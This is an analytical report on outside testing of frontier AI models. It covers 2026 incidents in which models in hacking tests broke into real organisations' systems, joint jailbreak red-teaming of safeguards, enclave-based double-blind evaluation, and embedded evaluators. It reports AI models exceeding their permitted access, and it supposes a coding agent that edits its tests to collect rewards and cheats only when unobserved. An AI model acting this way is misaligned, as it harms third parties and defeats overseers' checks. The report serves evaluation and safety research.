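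Anthropic discovered such a case after the break-in prompted it to review its old hacking tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, its models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Neither company realised that this was false before the review in late July, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

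OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that its models had also reached the internet through an error in an environment run by Irregular, and that one of them had broken into a real website. Anthropic says it identified its incidents on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. Some of that time was presumably spent working out what had happened, but other developers were also using Irregular and needed to know quickly.

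AISI, by contrast, had deliberately switched on internet access to imitate a real attacker's conditions. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm. It emphasised that no agent had escaped from the sandbox, because the open connection was part of the design.

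AISI accepted much of the blame. It hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet, and some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the permitted scope. It also had no live monitoring designed for the test. General security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff contained it within about an hour. OpenAI says AISI told it about the incident on 3 August.

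Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the organisations involved, which have reputations to protect. But their accounts are fairly unflattering, and the organisations agree that the main weakness was that nobody had adequately checked whether the actual limits on the models matched the intended ones. Anthropic and AISI have both said they are arranging outside reviews by METR.

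The organisations also drew similar lessons. AISI will now require a reason for allowing internet access, monitor tests as they run, and check that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Anthropic plans more rigorous checks on its partners and says it is approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees with testers on scope, isolation, credentials, monitoring, conditions for stopping, and notification of incidents.

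Anthropic's approach suits simple precautions. If both sides test the connection from inside the sandbox before a run, the duplication takes little effort and avoids the risk that each assumes the other has done it. The sides do need to divide the more demanding work. Before a risky test, they should agree in writing who will watch it, who can stop it, who will warn any outsiders affected and how quickly, and who will pay.

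Payment may be the most contentious of these. The developer and the evaluator both benefit from a realistic test, but if containment fails, much of the loss falls on organisations that had no say in the test. Each side therefore has some reason to spend less on containment than the public would want, even when it knows exactly what could go wrong.

Monitoring can also conflict with an evaluator's wish to keep its queries private, because a developer can't notice that a test has gone wrong if it can't see the test. An evaluator that insists on this privacy has to be able to monitor and stop the test without the developer's help.

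## Testing together while keeping secrets

Developers have secrets to protect too. The most valuable are usually a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Developers also hide their training methods from competitors. They rarely share training data, which may include customers' information or copyrighted work that could lead to lawsuits. Details of safeguards are sensitive because they would help people get around the safeguards.

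Evaluators mainly want to keep their private (held-out) tests out of models' training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from Xu and colleagues (2024) that benchmark data had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. The finding shows how easily questions spread, but because those benchmarks were public, it isn't evidence that developers break promises about private ones.

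### The case for mutual privacy

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use "mutual privacy" to mean protecting both sides' secrets during a test. They define the problem with sets. Let P_D be what the developer wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E what the evaluator needs from the developer. P_E and R_D are the same things with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when both pairs overlap:

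P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

For example, GPT-4 drew a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams, which seemed impressive. A web forum has a collection of TikZ animal drawings, and an evaluator can't tell how much the model worked out for itself without knowing whether its training data included drawings like these. The developer may want assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The easiest way to get it is to watch the evaluator's queries, but this reveals the test to the developer.

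Evaluators sometimes need to protect their methods as well as their test questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare AI testing to the Volkswagen scandal, in which some cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and changed how their emission controls worked. An AI developer could cheat more easily than Volkswagen did, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

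Second, they claim that current methods protect developers much better than evaluators. Most outside testing goes through an API, a connection to a model running on the developer's computers. The developer can read whatever the evaluator sends, and the evaluator can't verify a promise that the developer won't keep it. For this reason, the creators of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

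One objection is that developers can help more if they know what the evaluator is doing. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more access and information. Their reply is only partly convincing, because a developer that hasn't seen the test may not know which information is relevant.

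### Ways to test without showing everything

Controlled remote queries are the simplest option. The evaluator sends questions through an API and receives answers, sometimes with the probability the model gave each token. A more flexible version lets the evaluator run its own code on the model or its training data once the developer has read and approved the code. In both versions the developer keeps the weights and can see the evaluator's test.

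Encrypted computation reduces the need for that trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a score came from a particular model without revealing the weights, but the proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed still let the developer see the whole audit. Homomorphic encryption could also hide the questions from the developer. The evaluator would encrypt them, the developer would run the model on the encrypted text, and only the evaluator could decrypt the answers. Running a large model this way is far too slow for ordinary tests.

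A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything it holds in memory. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, so that people elsewhere can check it. Trask and colleagues describe a test in an enclave roughly as follows:

1. One side rents the enclave and starts it with the agreed software.
2. Each side checks the signed fingerprint.
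3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator its questions, along with the code each needs.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out sensitive parts, provided the hidden code uses only approved functions that can't send data out.
5. When both sides approve, the enclave runs the test.
6. The enclave sends the result to whoever the two sides have chosen and shuts down.

| Method | What goes in | What the developer sees | What the evaluator sees | What they must still trust | Main cost |
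|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | Questions | Questions and answers | Answers, sometimes token probabilities | The developer's word on logging and on which model it is running | Staff time |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights and questions | Everything | The result and a proof | The mathematics and the software | Heavy computing |
| Homomorphic encryption | Weights and encrypted questions | The number and rough length of the questions | Answers | The mathematics, the software and the developer's choice of model | Very heavy computing |
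| Secure enclave | Encrypted weights and questions | Approved code and agreed results | Approved code and agreed results | The chip maker, the cloud company and the software inside | Staff time and special hardware |

Bucknall and colleagues also suggest using a neutral intermediary who could see both sides' secrets. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and the two sides would have to find an intermediary they both trusted.

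Enclaves are currently the most practical way to protect both sides, but they can fail. Their security depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not conspiring against the users, and on the keys inside the chip staying secret. Mistakes in the surrounding software can also expose data. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in an enclave system that Meta built for private messages. Eight of them could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy protections.

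The side that starts an enclave can switch it off, so a developer that started one could stop a dangerous test without being able to read it, if the evaluator warned the developer in time.

### Trials with real models

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software called PySyft, ran a trial with Anthropic and Britain's institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes it as a successful demonstration that a government body and an AI company can negotiate and enforce shared control over an evaluation. The trial did demonstrate the procedure, but neither side put a real secret at risk. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the model was GPT-2, which was already public, and that the test data consisted of five rows from a public biology dataset. The exercise took 28 minutes and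 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time.

Google DeepMind announced a more serious trial in August 2026, using its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as weapons, hacking and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google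 could not see the prompts or responses.

The technical report doesn't give the number of prompts or any scores, so the trial is evidence about the method but not about the model's safety. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge gaps in the method. Some of Google's code stayed hidden but wasn't restricted to approved functions, because rewriting it would have been too much work. The evaluators couldn't check the enclave's operating system by rebuilding it exactly from its source code. Google's own services signed and verified the software's fingerprint, and the enclave ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators still had to trust the company whose model they were testing. Using another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did, would reduce this problem.

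Even so, the arrangement was probably better than a promise not to log queries, because an employee can leave logging on by accident, while reading the prompts in this trial would presumably have taken deliberate effort.

Larger tests will be harder. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but the figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the chip. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes experiments in which the main bottleneck was moving encrypted data between the ordinary processor and the Nvidia chip. The largest models need many chips, and the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model's design. Agents would add further difficulties because secrets could leak through each tool or internet connection. For now, though, Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing.

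### Access and time

Privacy techniques are useful only if the evaluator gets enough access in the first place. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat access as a combination of the model, information about it, and time. They propose three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before:

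| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers and reasoning, earlier checkpoints, versions without safety training, filters on or off | Further training, sampling controls, token probabilities, filters' responses | Internal activity, custom training objectives, full access to filters |
| Information | System prompt, sensitive training topics, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Methods of internal tests, settings for tools and sampling | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filters' thresholds |
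| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The levels are based on public information and on one reading of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Charnock and colleagues admit is open to interpretation. They think Level 2 is clearly feasible for developers.

Many real tests don't reach even Level 1 because evaluators don't get the time it requires. Some evaluators get no access before release and have to use the commercial product, with its safeguards and usage limits. Apollo Research and Britain's institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no leading company that gave evaluators more than 20 business days. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has since suggested that developers share models up to 30 days before release, according to Business Standard's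 *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. That would be about 21 business days at most.

### Risks that evaluators can't pursue

Limited access can lead an evaluator to drop a risk from its testing list. For example, if the public version of a model refuses to help with a pathogen, the evaluator learns something about the model's safeguards but very little about how much it could help without them. The evaluator can learn much more from a version without safety training, which is available at Level 1. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation often gets models with reduced or no safeguards.

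Testing safeguards themselves is easier at Level 2. An evaluator who can see the filter's score, and not only refusals, can tell whether an attack nearly worked. If a new wording lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.6, for example, the evaluator might try similar wordings. Anthropic has given the American and British institutes such scores. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that sustained work also helps outside teams find more complex weaknesses.

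Level 2 also helps evaluators detect rare behaviour. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting its answer to a certain question with a dangerous command. An evaluator would have to ask the question about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once, but an evaluator who can see the probabilities of all possible next tokens would need only one query. This works well only when the behaviour shows up in the first few tokens.

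Backdoors are even harder to test for, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. An evaluator that can only ask the model questions would have to guess the trigger. Charnock and colleagues recommend Level 3 methods, which have worked better on open models, but they knew of no external evaluator that had tried them on a closed one. An evaluator that considered backdoors the most urgent risk would have had to study open models or choose a different risk.

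More time can't replace deeper access, but both affect what evaluators can test. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests. These evaluators therefore have to use tests they already have, which favours the risks the field already studies.

### Non-logging guarantees and proxy models

The AI Security Institute asked for non-logging guarantees in October 2024. At the time, it was also considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be available earlier than the model due for release and similar enough to stand in for it. The institute called the definition of "similar" an open scientific question.

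An evaluator can check a proxy by repeating some of the tests on the final model. Suppose the evaluator runs 500 tasks on the proxy over a month and then 50 of the same kind on the final model in two days. If the final model succeeds about half the time, the margin of error on those 50 tasks is about 14 percentage points. The check would catch only a large change, so the evaluator should put extra effort into any result close to a threshold.

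Developers have since shared more early checkpoints, as OpenAI did with o3, but the basic problem remains. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during a 20-day test, and a longer test makes this more likely.

There has been more progress on logging. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that zero-logging protocols and contracts "have long kept external test prompts confidential". But the technical report, which all three also signed, says that these arrangements might not prevent accidental leaks. Enclaves offer a partial check on these promises. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on similar methods and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. Anthropic has also committed to prototyping "provable inference", according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation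 FAR.AI. This would tie a model's answers to a specific set of weights, which could help evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use.

In 2026, Britain's institute had the more basic problem of getting access to models at all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In September, the institute said that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. In October, a British minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but didn't list them all. An enclave might ease fears about losing the weights, but it wouldn't help if a government didn't want foreign officials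 to know what a model could do.

### Sharing the threat but not the questions

Keeping a test secret protects it but can hide the evaluator's priorities. A developer that receives only a low score may not know what worried the evaluator or what to fix. The public also can't tell whether a secret test was good. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators and keeping tests only as private as the subject requires.

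Evaluators can also disclose only part of a test. They can describe the threat and the scoring rule, perhaps with a few old or invented examples, and keep the real questions private. In the earlier bookkeeping example, the developer discovered that its own test checked only whether the totals matched. It could have learned this from the evaluator's scoring rule without seeing any of the invoices.

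DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with the American centre, is a real example. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it has 600 questions about chemistry with ambiguous uses, such as a process that could make either a useful or a harmful material. Scale describes the data as held out but has disclosed the subject and some results from about 30 models. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. A developer can learn from this that the evaluators care about ambiguous requests as well as openly malicious ones, and can write its own questions to test how its models handle them.

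The main risk of partial disclosure is that developers will train their agents just to score well on the test. If the bookkeeping test checked only the ledger, a developer could teach its agent to leave the ledger alone without teaching it to report the missing payment. Disclosing the threat is safer, because a developer that responds by making its agent more honest in general has done what the evaluator wanted.

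An evaluator can reduce the risk by disclosing its test in stages. It could describe the threat early, reveal the scoring rule once the developer has frozen the checkpoint, and publish the questions when it retires them. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions before the test, so that anyone could later confirm it hadn't changed them. The developer could still train its next model on the disclosed rule, so the evaluator would need to keep writing new tests.

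Sometimes even the threat is secret, and a government institute may be able to tell a developer only that it is worried about chemistry. The developer then has to decide whether to trust the institute's judgment.

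## What joint tests have found

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic shared closely guarded details of their safeguards with government testers. The two companies also tested each other's models, and an international network of government institutes ran a series of joint exercises. Most of this work found faults in the models or the tests. But fixing a fault doesn't show that a developer has changed its testing priorities, since it can go on testing for the same things as before.

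### OpenAI and two government institutes

By July 2025, OpenAI had worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for more than a year, mainly on its models' abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. That month, the two organizations looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could use websites and a computer for a customer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI got early access, which helped it understand how the system worked, and later attacked the released version.

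CAISI found two previously unknown flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the customer on websites where they had logged in. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but later found a way past them that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI and OpenAI had little to disagree about, since a hijacked agent would hurt OpenAI as well as its customers.

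In May 2025, Britain's AISI began testing whether users could get around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI shared prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that AISI could examine the others separately.

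The teams met about once a week. AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and AISI would try again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, and retraining some of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous content. It also made AISI's findings part of its own testing by measuring its monitoring system against a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work for many different harmful requests. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the company still uses them.

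OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. New universal attacks required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while testers were developing them, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing one. Some of the flaws AISI found would have been much harder for criminals to discover, because they don't get the help AISI had. The fixes may therefore have removed less danger than the number of reports suggests.

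Anthropic worked with both institutes on the classifiers that protect its Claude models. It patched some weaknesses individually, but after one universal jailbreak it restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack. The institutes also advised Anthropic on what evidence its threat models needed and how to monitor models after release. Anthropic calls this advice invaluable but gives no example of a test it changed as a result.

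The institutes published much less than the companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's work led to concrete security improvements. Both statements refer readers to the companies' posts for the findings. The institutes evidently didn't object to those posts, but the public still has only the companies' accounts of how serious the flaws were and how well the fixes worked.

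### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of the filters around their models to let the tests run. The models are now old, so the results are mainly useful as evidence about the method.

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Other company's models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
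| Main subjects | Help with misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, hallucination, scheming |
| Better results | o3 and o4-mini matched or beat Claude overall | Claude was good at putting a system's instructions before a user's |
| Worse results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests | Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini |

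Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, found no severely misaligned model at either company, but found that every model except o3 struggled with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Models sometimes encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional, often after suggesting that they seek help.

The companies' choice of tests affected what they learned about refusals. Anthropic looked for refusals of fairly harmless requests in extreme scenarios and found them in about 4% of o3's transcripts and less than 1% of Sonnet 4's. OpenAI (2025) asked factual questions to see whether models would make things up, and the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers. Claude looked less cautious than o3 in Anthropic's tests but more cautious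 in OpenAI's. Both results can be right, because a model that readily helps with a task may still decline to guess at a fact.

Both companies admitted that the comparison was unfair in places. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-only scaffold built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their tools in about 6% of transcripts. Anthropic also couldn't preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns. In a test of whether models could secretly carry out a harmful side task, Claude succeeded much more often than OpenAI's models. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to these technical problems, so the raw scores probably exaggerate how dangerous Claude was by comparison.

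Other problems favoured Claude. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions replayed conversations that human attackers had developed against particular models. OpenAI says it had aimed the examples at its own models, so Claude's good result was unsurprising. But Anthropic had designed some of its scenarios around Claude's known faults, which put Claude at a disadvantage.

Automatic scoring also made the results less reliable. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI's grader often marked a tactful redirection as a failure, and it made this mistake more often with Claude. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini. This conclusion is believable because it favored a competitor. Anthropic's grader was a Claude model. The identity of the model being scored was usually hidden from it, but it might still have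 given higher scores to answers that resembled its own.

It's hard to find a product change that the exercise clearly caused. OpenAI says GPT-5 improved on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse, but it launched the model only about a month after the testing ended and had already made sycophancy a major area of work. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.1 did better than Opus 4 on misuse and sycophancy, but doesn't attribute this to OpenAI's tests.

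There is slightly more evidence of an effect on testing. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and of models' tendency towards spiritual talk because they covered behaviour outside its own priorities, but it did not commit to running such tests. Anthropic says the exercise revealed many ways to improve its evaluations. But it expects closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of its work because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. It prefers to publish tests for anyone to use.

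### The international exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, began in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its joint exercises mostly examined how to test models, so they are better evidence about disagreements among evaluators than about disagreements between evaluators and developers.

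In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download, on three public benchmarks. They knew at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy, but they wanted to compare methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's. The institutes shared their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and extracted the final answers differently. After they removed these differences, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

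The scores on a reading test also differed, though nobody had made a mistake. Britain measured the model's score at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions. Their score better reflects what the model could do with help, while the others better reflect what a casual user would get. Testers can't settle which of these matters more by sharing code.

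In the second exercise, on language, members translated 6,000 prompts and tested two models in ten languages, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The third joint test was about agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, explain that members chose these risks after considering published research and real uses of AI. Members took most of their tasks from seven public datasets, and Kenya wrote ten more about fraud. Few suitable datasets existed, so members had to adapt some tests meant for chatbots. The final set had 156 tasks in each of nine languages.

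Members then had to agree on what counted as safe. Some thought a task was harmless, while others thought it was malicious. For example, an agent might send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Whether the agent passes depends on whether that is considered acceptable. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test.

The larger of the two models passed about 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller about 23%. An agent could fail a task by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless task or, in some scenarios, by failing to use its tools correctly. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in an execution failure.

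Language made little difference to the pass rate, which was slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the larger model. Each language had a single run of 156 tasks, so a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks. Poor translations added more noise, since a name might change in the task but not in the tool the agent had to use.

Language had a clearer effect on scoring. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, as did people fluent in each language. One model disagreed with the human judges on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually more lenient than the human judges, sometimes passing an agent that had started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. In Mandarin, though, both were stricter. A developer that tested its agents in many languages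 with one automatic judge could therefore be wrong about which languages they were least safe in.

In the other part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave hacking tasks to two open models and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on scores. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. Only one model did worse at a higher temperature, which makes output more random. That model also ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, but doubling its budget to 5 million tokens barely helped.

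This last result seems to conflict with AISI's own hacking test, in which a much larger token budget greatly improved performance. The models in the joint exercise may have been too weak to use the extra tokens well. If so, a setting that made no difference to one model could still affect the next model's results.

### The network's guidance

In July 2026 the network published advice for outside testers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* builds on members' work and on guidance from NIST, so the joint exercises are at most one of its sources. Still, much of it would have prevented the problems they ran into. It advises evaluators to:

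- decide why they are running a test before choosing one
- score every model by the same rules, but vary the prompts if the aim is to find a model's best performance
- check automatic judges against people on a representative sample
- keep full logs and record the version and settings of the model
- start with small runs and investigate large differences from the developer's published scores

Evaluators should also improve their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another. The network suggests holding back 20% to 30% of the questions as a starting point. This would be difficult with a small test, because a quarter of 156 tasks is only 39, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points when the pass rate is near 50%. The network acknowledges that the number of questions matters more than the percentage.

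The guidance is sound, but it mostly covers existing automated tests of what models can do. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of what models are inclined to do, and the problems specific to testing agents, although much of the advice would be useful for agents too. It therefore doesn't cover most of what AISI did with OpenAI or what the two companies did with each other. It also doesn't help a developer and an evaluator decide which risk to test first.

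### Faults fixed and priorities changed

| Joint test | Faults fixed | Reported effect on later testing | Who described the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and CAISI | Two security flaws | Plans for more joint work on agents | OpenAI |
| OpenAI and AISI | Several weaknesses in safeguards | Monitoring measured against AISI's attacks | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, CAISI and AISI | Several weaknesses, one through a redesign | Advice on evidence and monitoring | Anthropic |
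| Anthropic and OpenAI | None clearly caused by the exercise | Unspecified improvements to Anthropic's tests | Both companies |
| International exercises | Errors in the tests | Advice on scoring, settings and translation | The institutes |

The evidence that joint testing helps fix faults is fairly good. Accounts of the work with CAISI and AISI describe specific flaws and repairs, and the institutes have publicly endorsed the collaborations.

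The evidence that joint testing changes developers' priorities is much weaker. Biology was already one of OpenAI's tracked categories when AISI started work, and OpenAI's own policies defined the misuse AISI was looking for. AISI changed how OpenAI tested for a risk that both already took seriously. None of these cases shows an outsider persuading a developer to give a neglected risk higher priority.

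These cases are also a selected sample. A company has little reason to write about a joint test that found nothing, or found a flaw it decided not to fix. The governments involved wanted to show that voluntary cooperation works.

Nobody knows what separate testing would have found. OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, and those testers might eventually have found some of the same flaws. OpenAI says deeper access made certain flaws much easier to find, which is plausible. But an evaluator could have the same access without weekly meetings, so the benefit of access doesn't show how much the meetings added.

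A fairer comparison would give two equally skilled teams the same access and number of days. One team would work with the developer's engineers and the other alone, and an independent judge would compare the serious flaws each found. To show whether its priorities changed, the developer could write down its testing plan before the exercise and afterwards publish a summary of what it changed and why. Some changes might be due to a new law or a recent scandal rather than the exercise, but readers could at least see whether the plan had changed.

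## External evaluators working inside developers

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, usually on the developer's computers and with access to systems that customers never see. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host such evaluators in late 2026. The main argument for the practice, made by Apollo Research, is that testing the final checkpoint is too late to catch some risks from training and internal use.

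### Why the final checkpoint isn't enough

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent by rewarding it each time its program passes a set of tests. The agent learns to edit the tests and collects thousands of rewards this way before an engineer closes the loophole. An evaluator who gets the finished agent a month later may see nothing wrong. The agent may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to cheat only when nobody seems to be watching, and its answers could look the same in both cases. The training records contain more clues, such as how long the cheating went on and whether it stopped when the engineer fixed the tests.

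Apollo Research expects this problem to get worse. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says models can begin to reason at length about oversight during ordinary training. Apollo worries that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could teach more capable models to game their overseers. It still tests current models for scheming, but only as its second priority, because such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". An embedded evaluator can at least see the next generation while it is still in training.

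Developers also use models they haven't released. When METR studied Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, it learned of three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's staff were already working with the most capable internal model, which an evaluator limited to released products could not have tested.

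This is an argument for access to records and unreleased models, which a developer could send to an evaluator's own office. But developers are more willing to show sensitive material on their own machines. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that working in OpenAI's environment will give Transluce information that external evaluators have not generally had. An evaluator on site can also ask an engineer what a strange log entry means, if the developer allows it.

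### The terms in late 2026

The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with three of OpenAI's four arrangements as of late November 2026. A dash means the term is unclear.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | METR's own, on risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims | METR's own, within one training run | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are |
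| Access | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Samples of checkpoints, training and test runs, and monitoring records | A few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | - | - |
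| Payment | None, apart from free access | - | None, apart from free access | None, but OpenAI covers computing |
| Duration | Began by October 2026 | Four months | - | Six weeks from early December |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | - | Any non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Appeal or protest | METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | - | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee |

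### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts its external evaluators into three tiers. NDTV reports that those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public. The third tier, which so far includes only METR, has similar publication rights and gives evaluators access like an employee's.

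METR's six-person team has company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The team can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can insist on redactions in a few narrow categories. METR can then say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

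Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares this arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who reviews them, while a bank doesn't choose its examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI developer, because they will spend most of their time trying to keep up with its documents. Krell's industry sells security work, but his point is reasonable. A team with access to almost everything still has to decide what to read first, so employee-level access makes its priorities more important.

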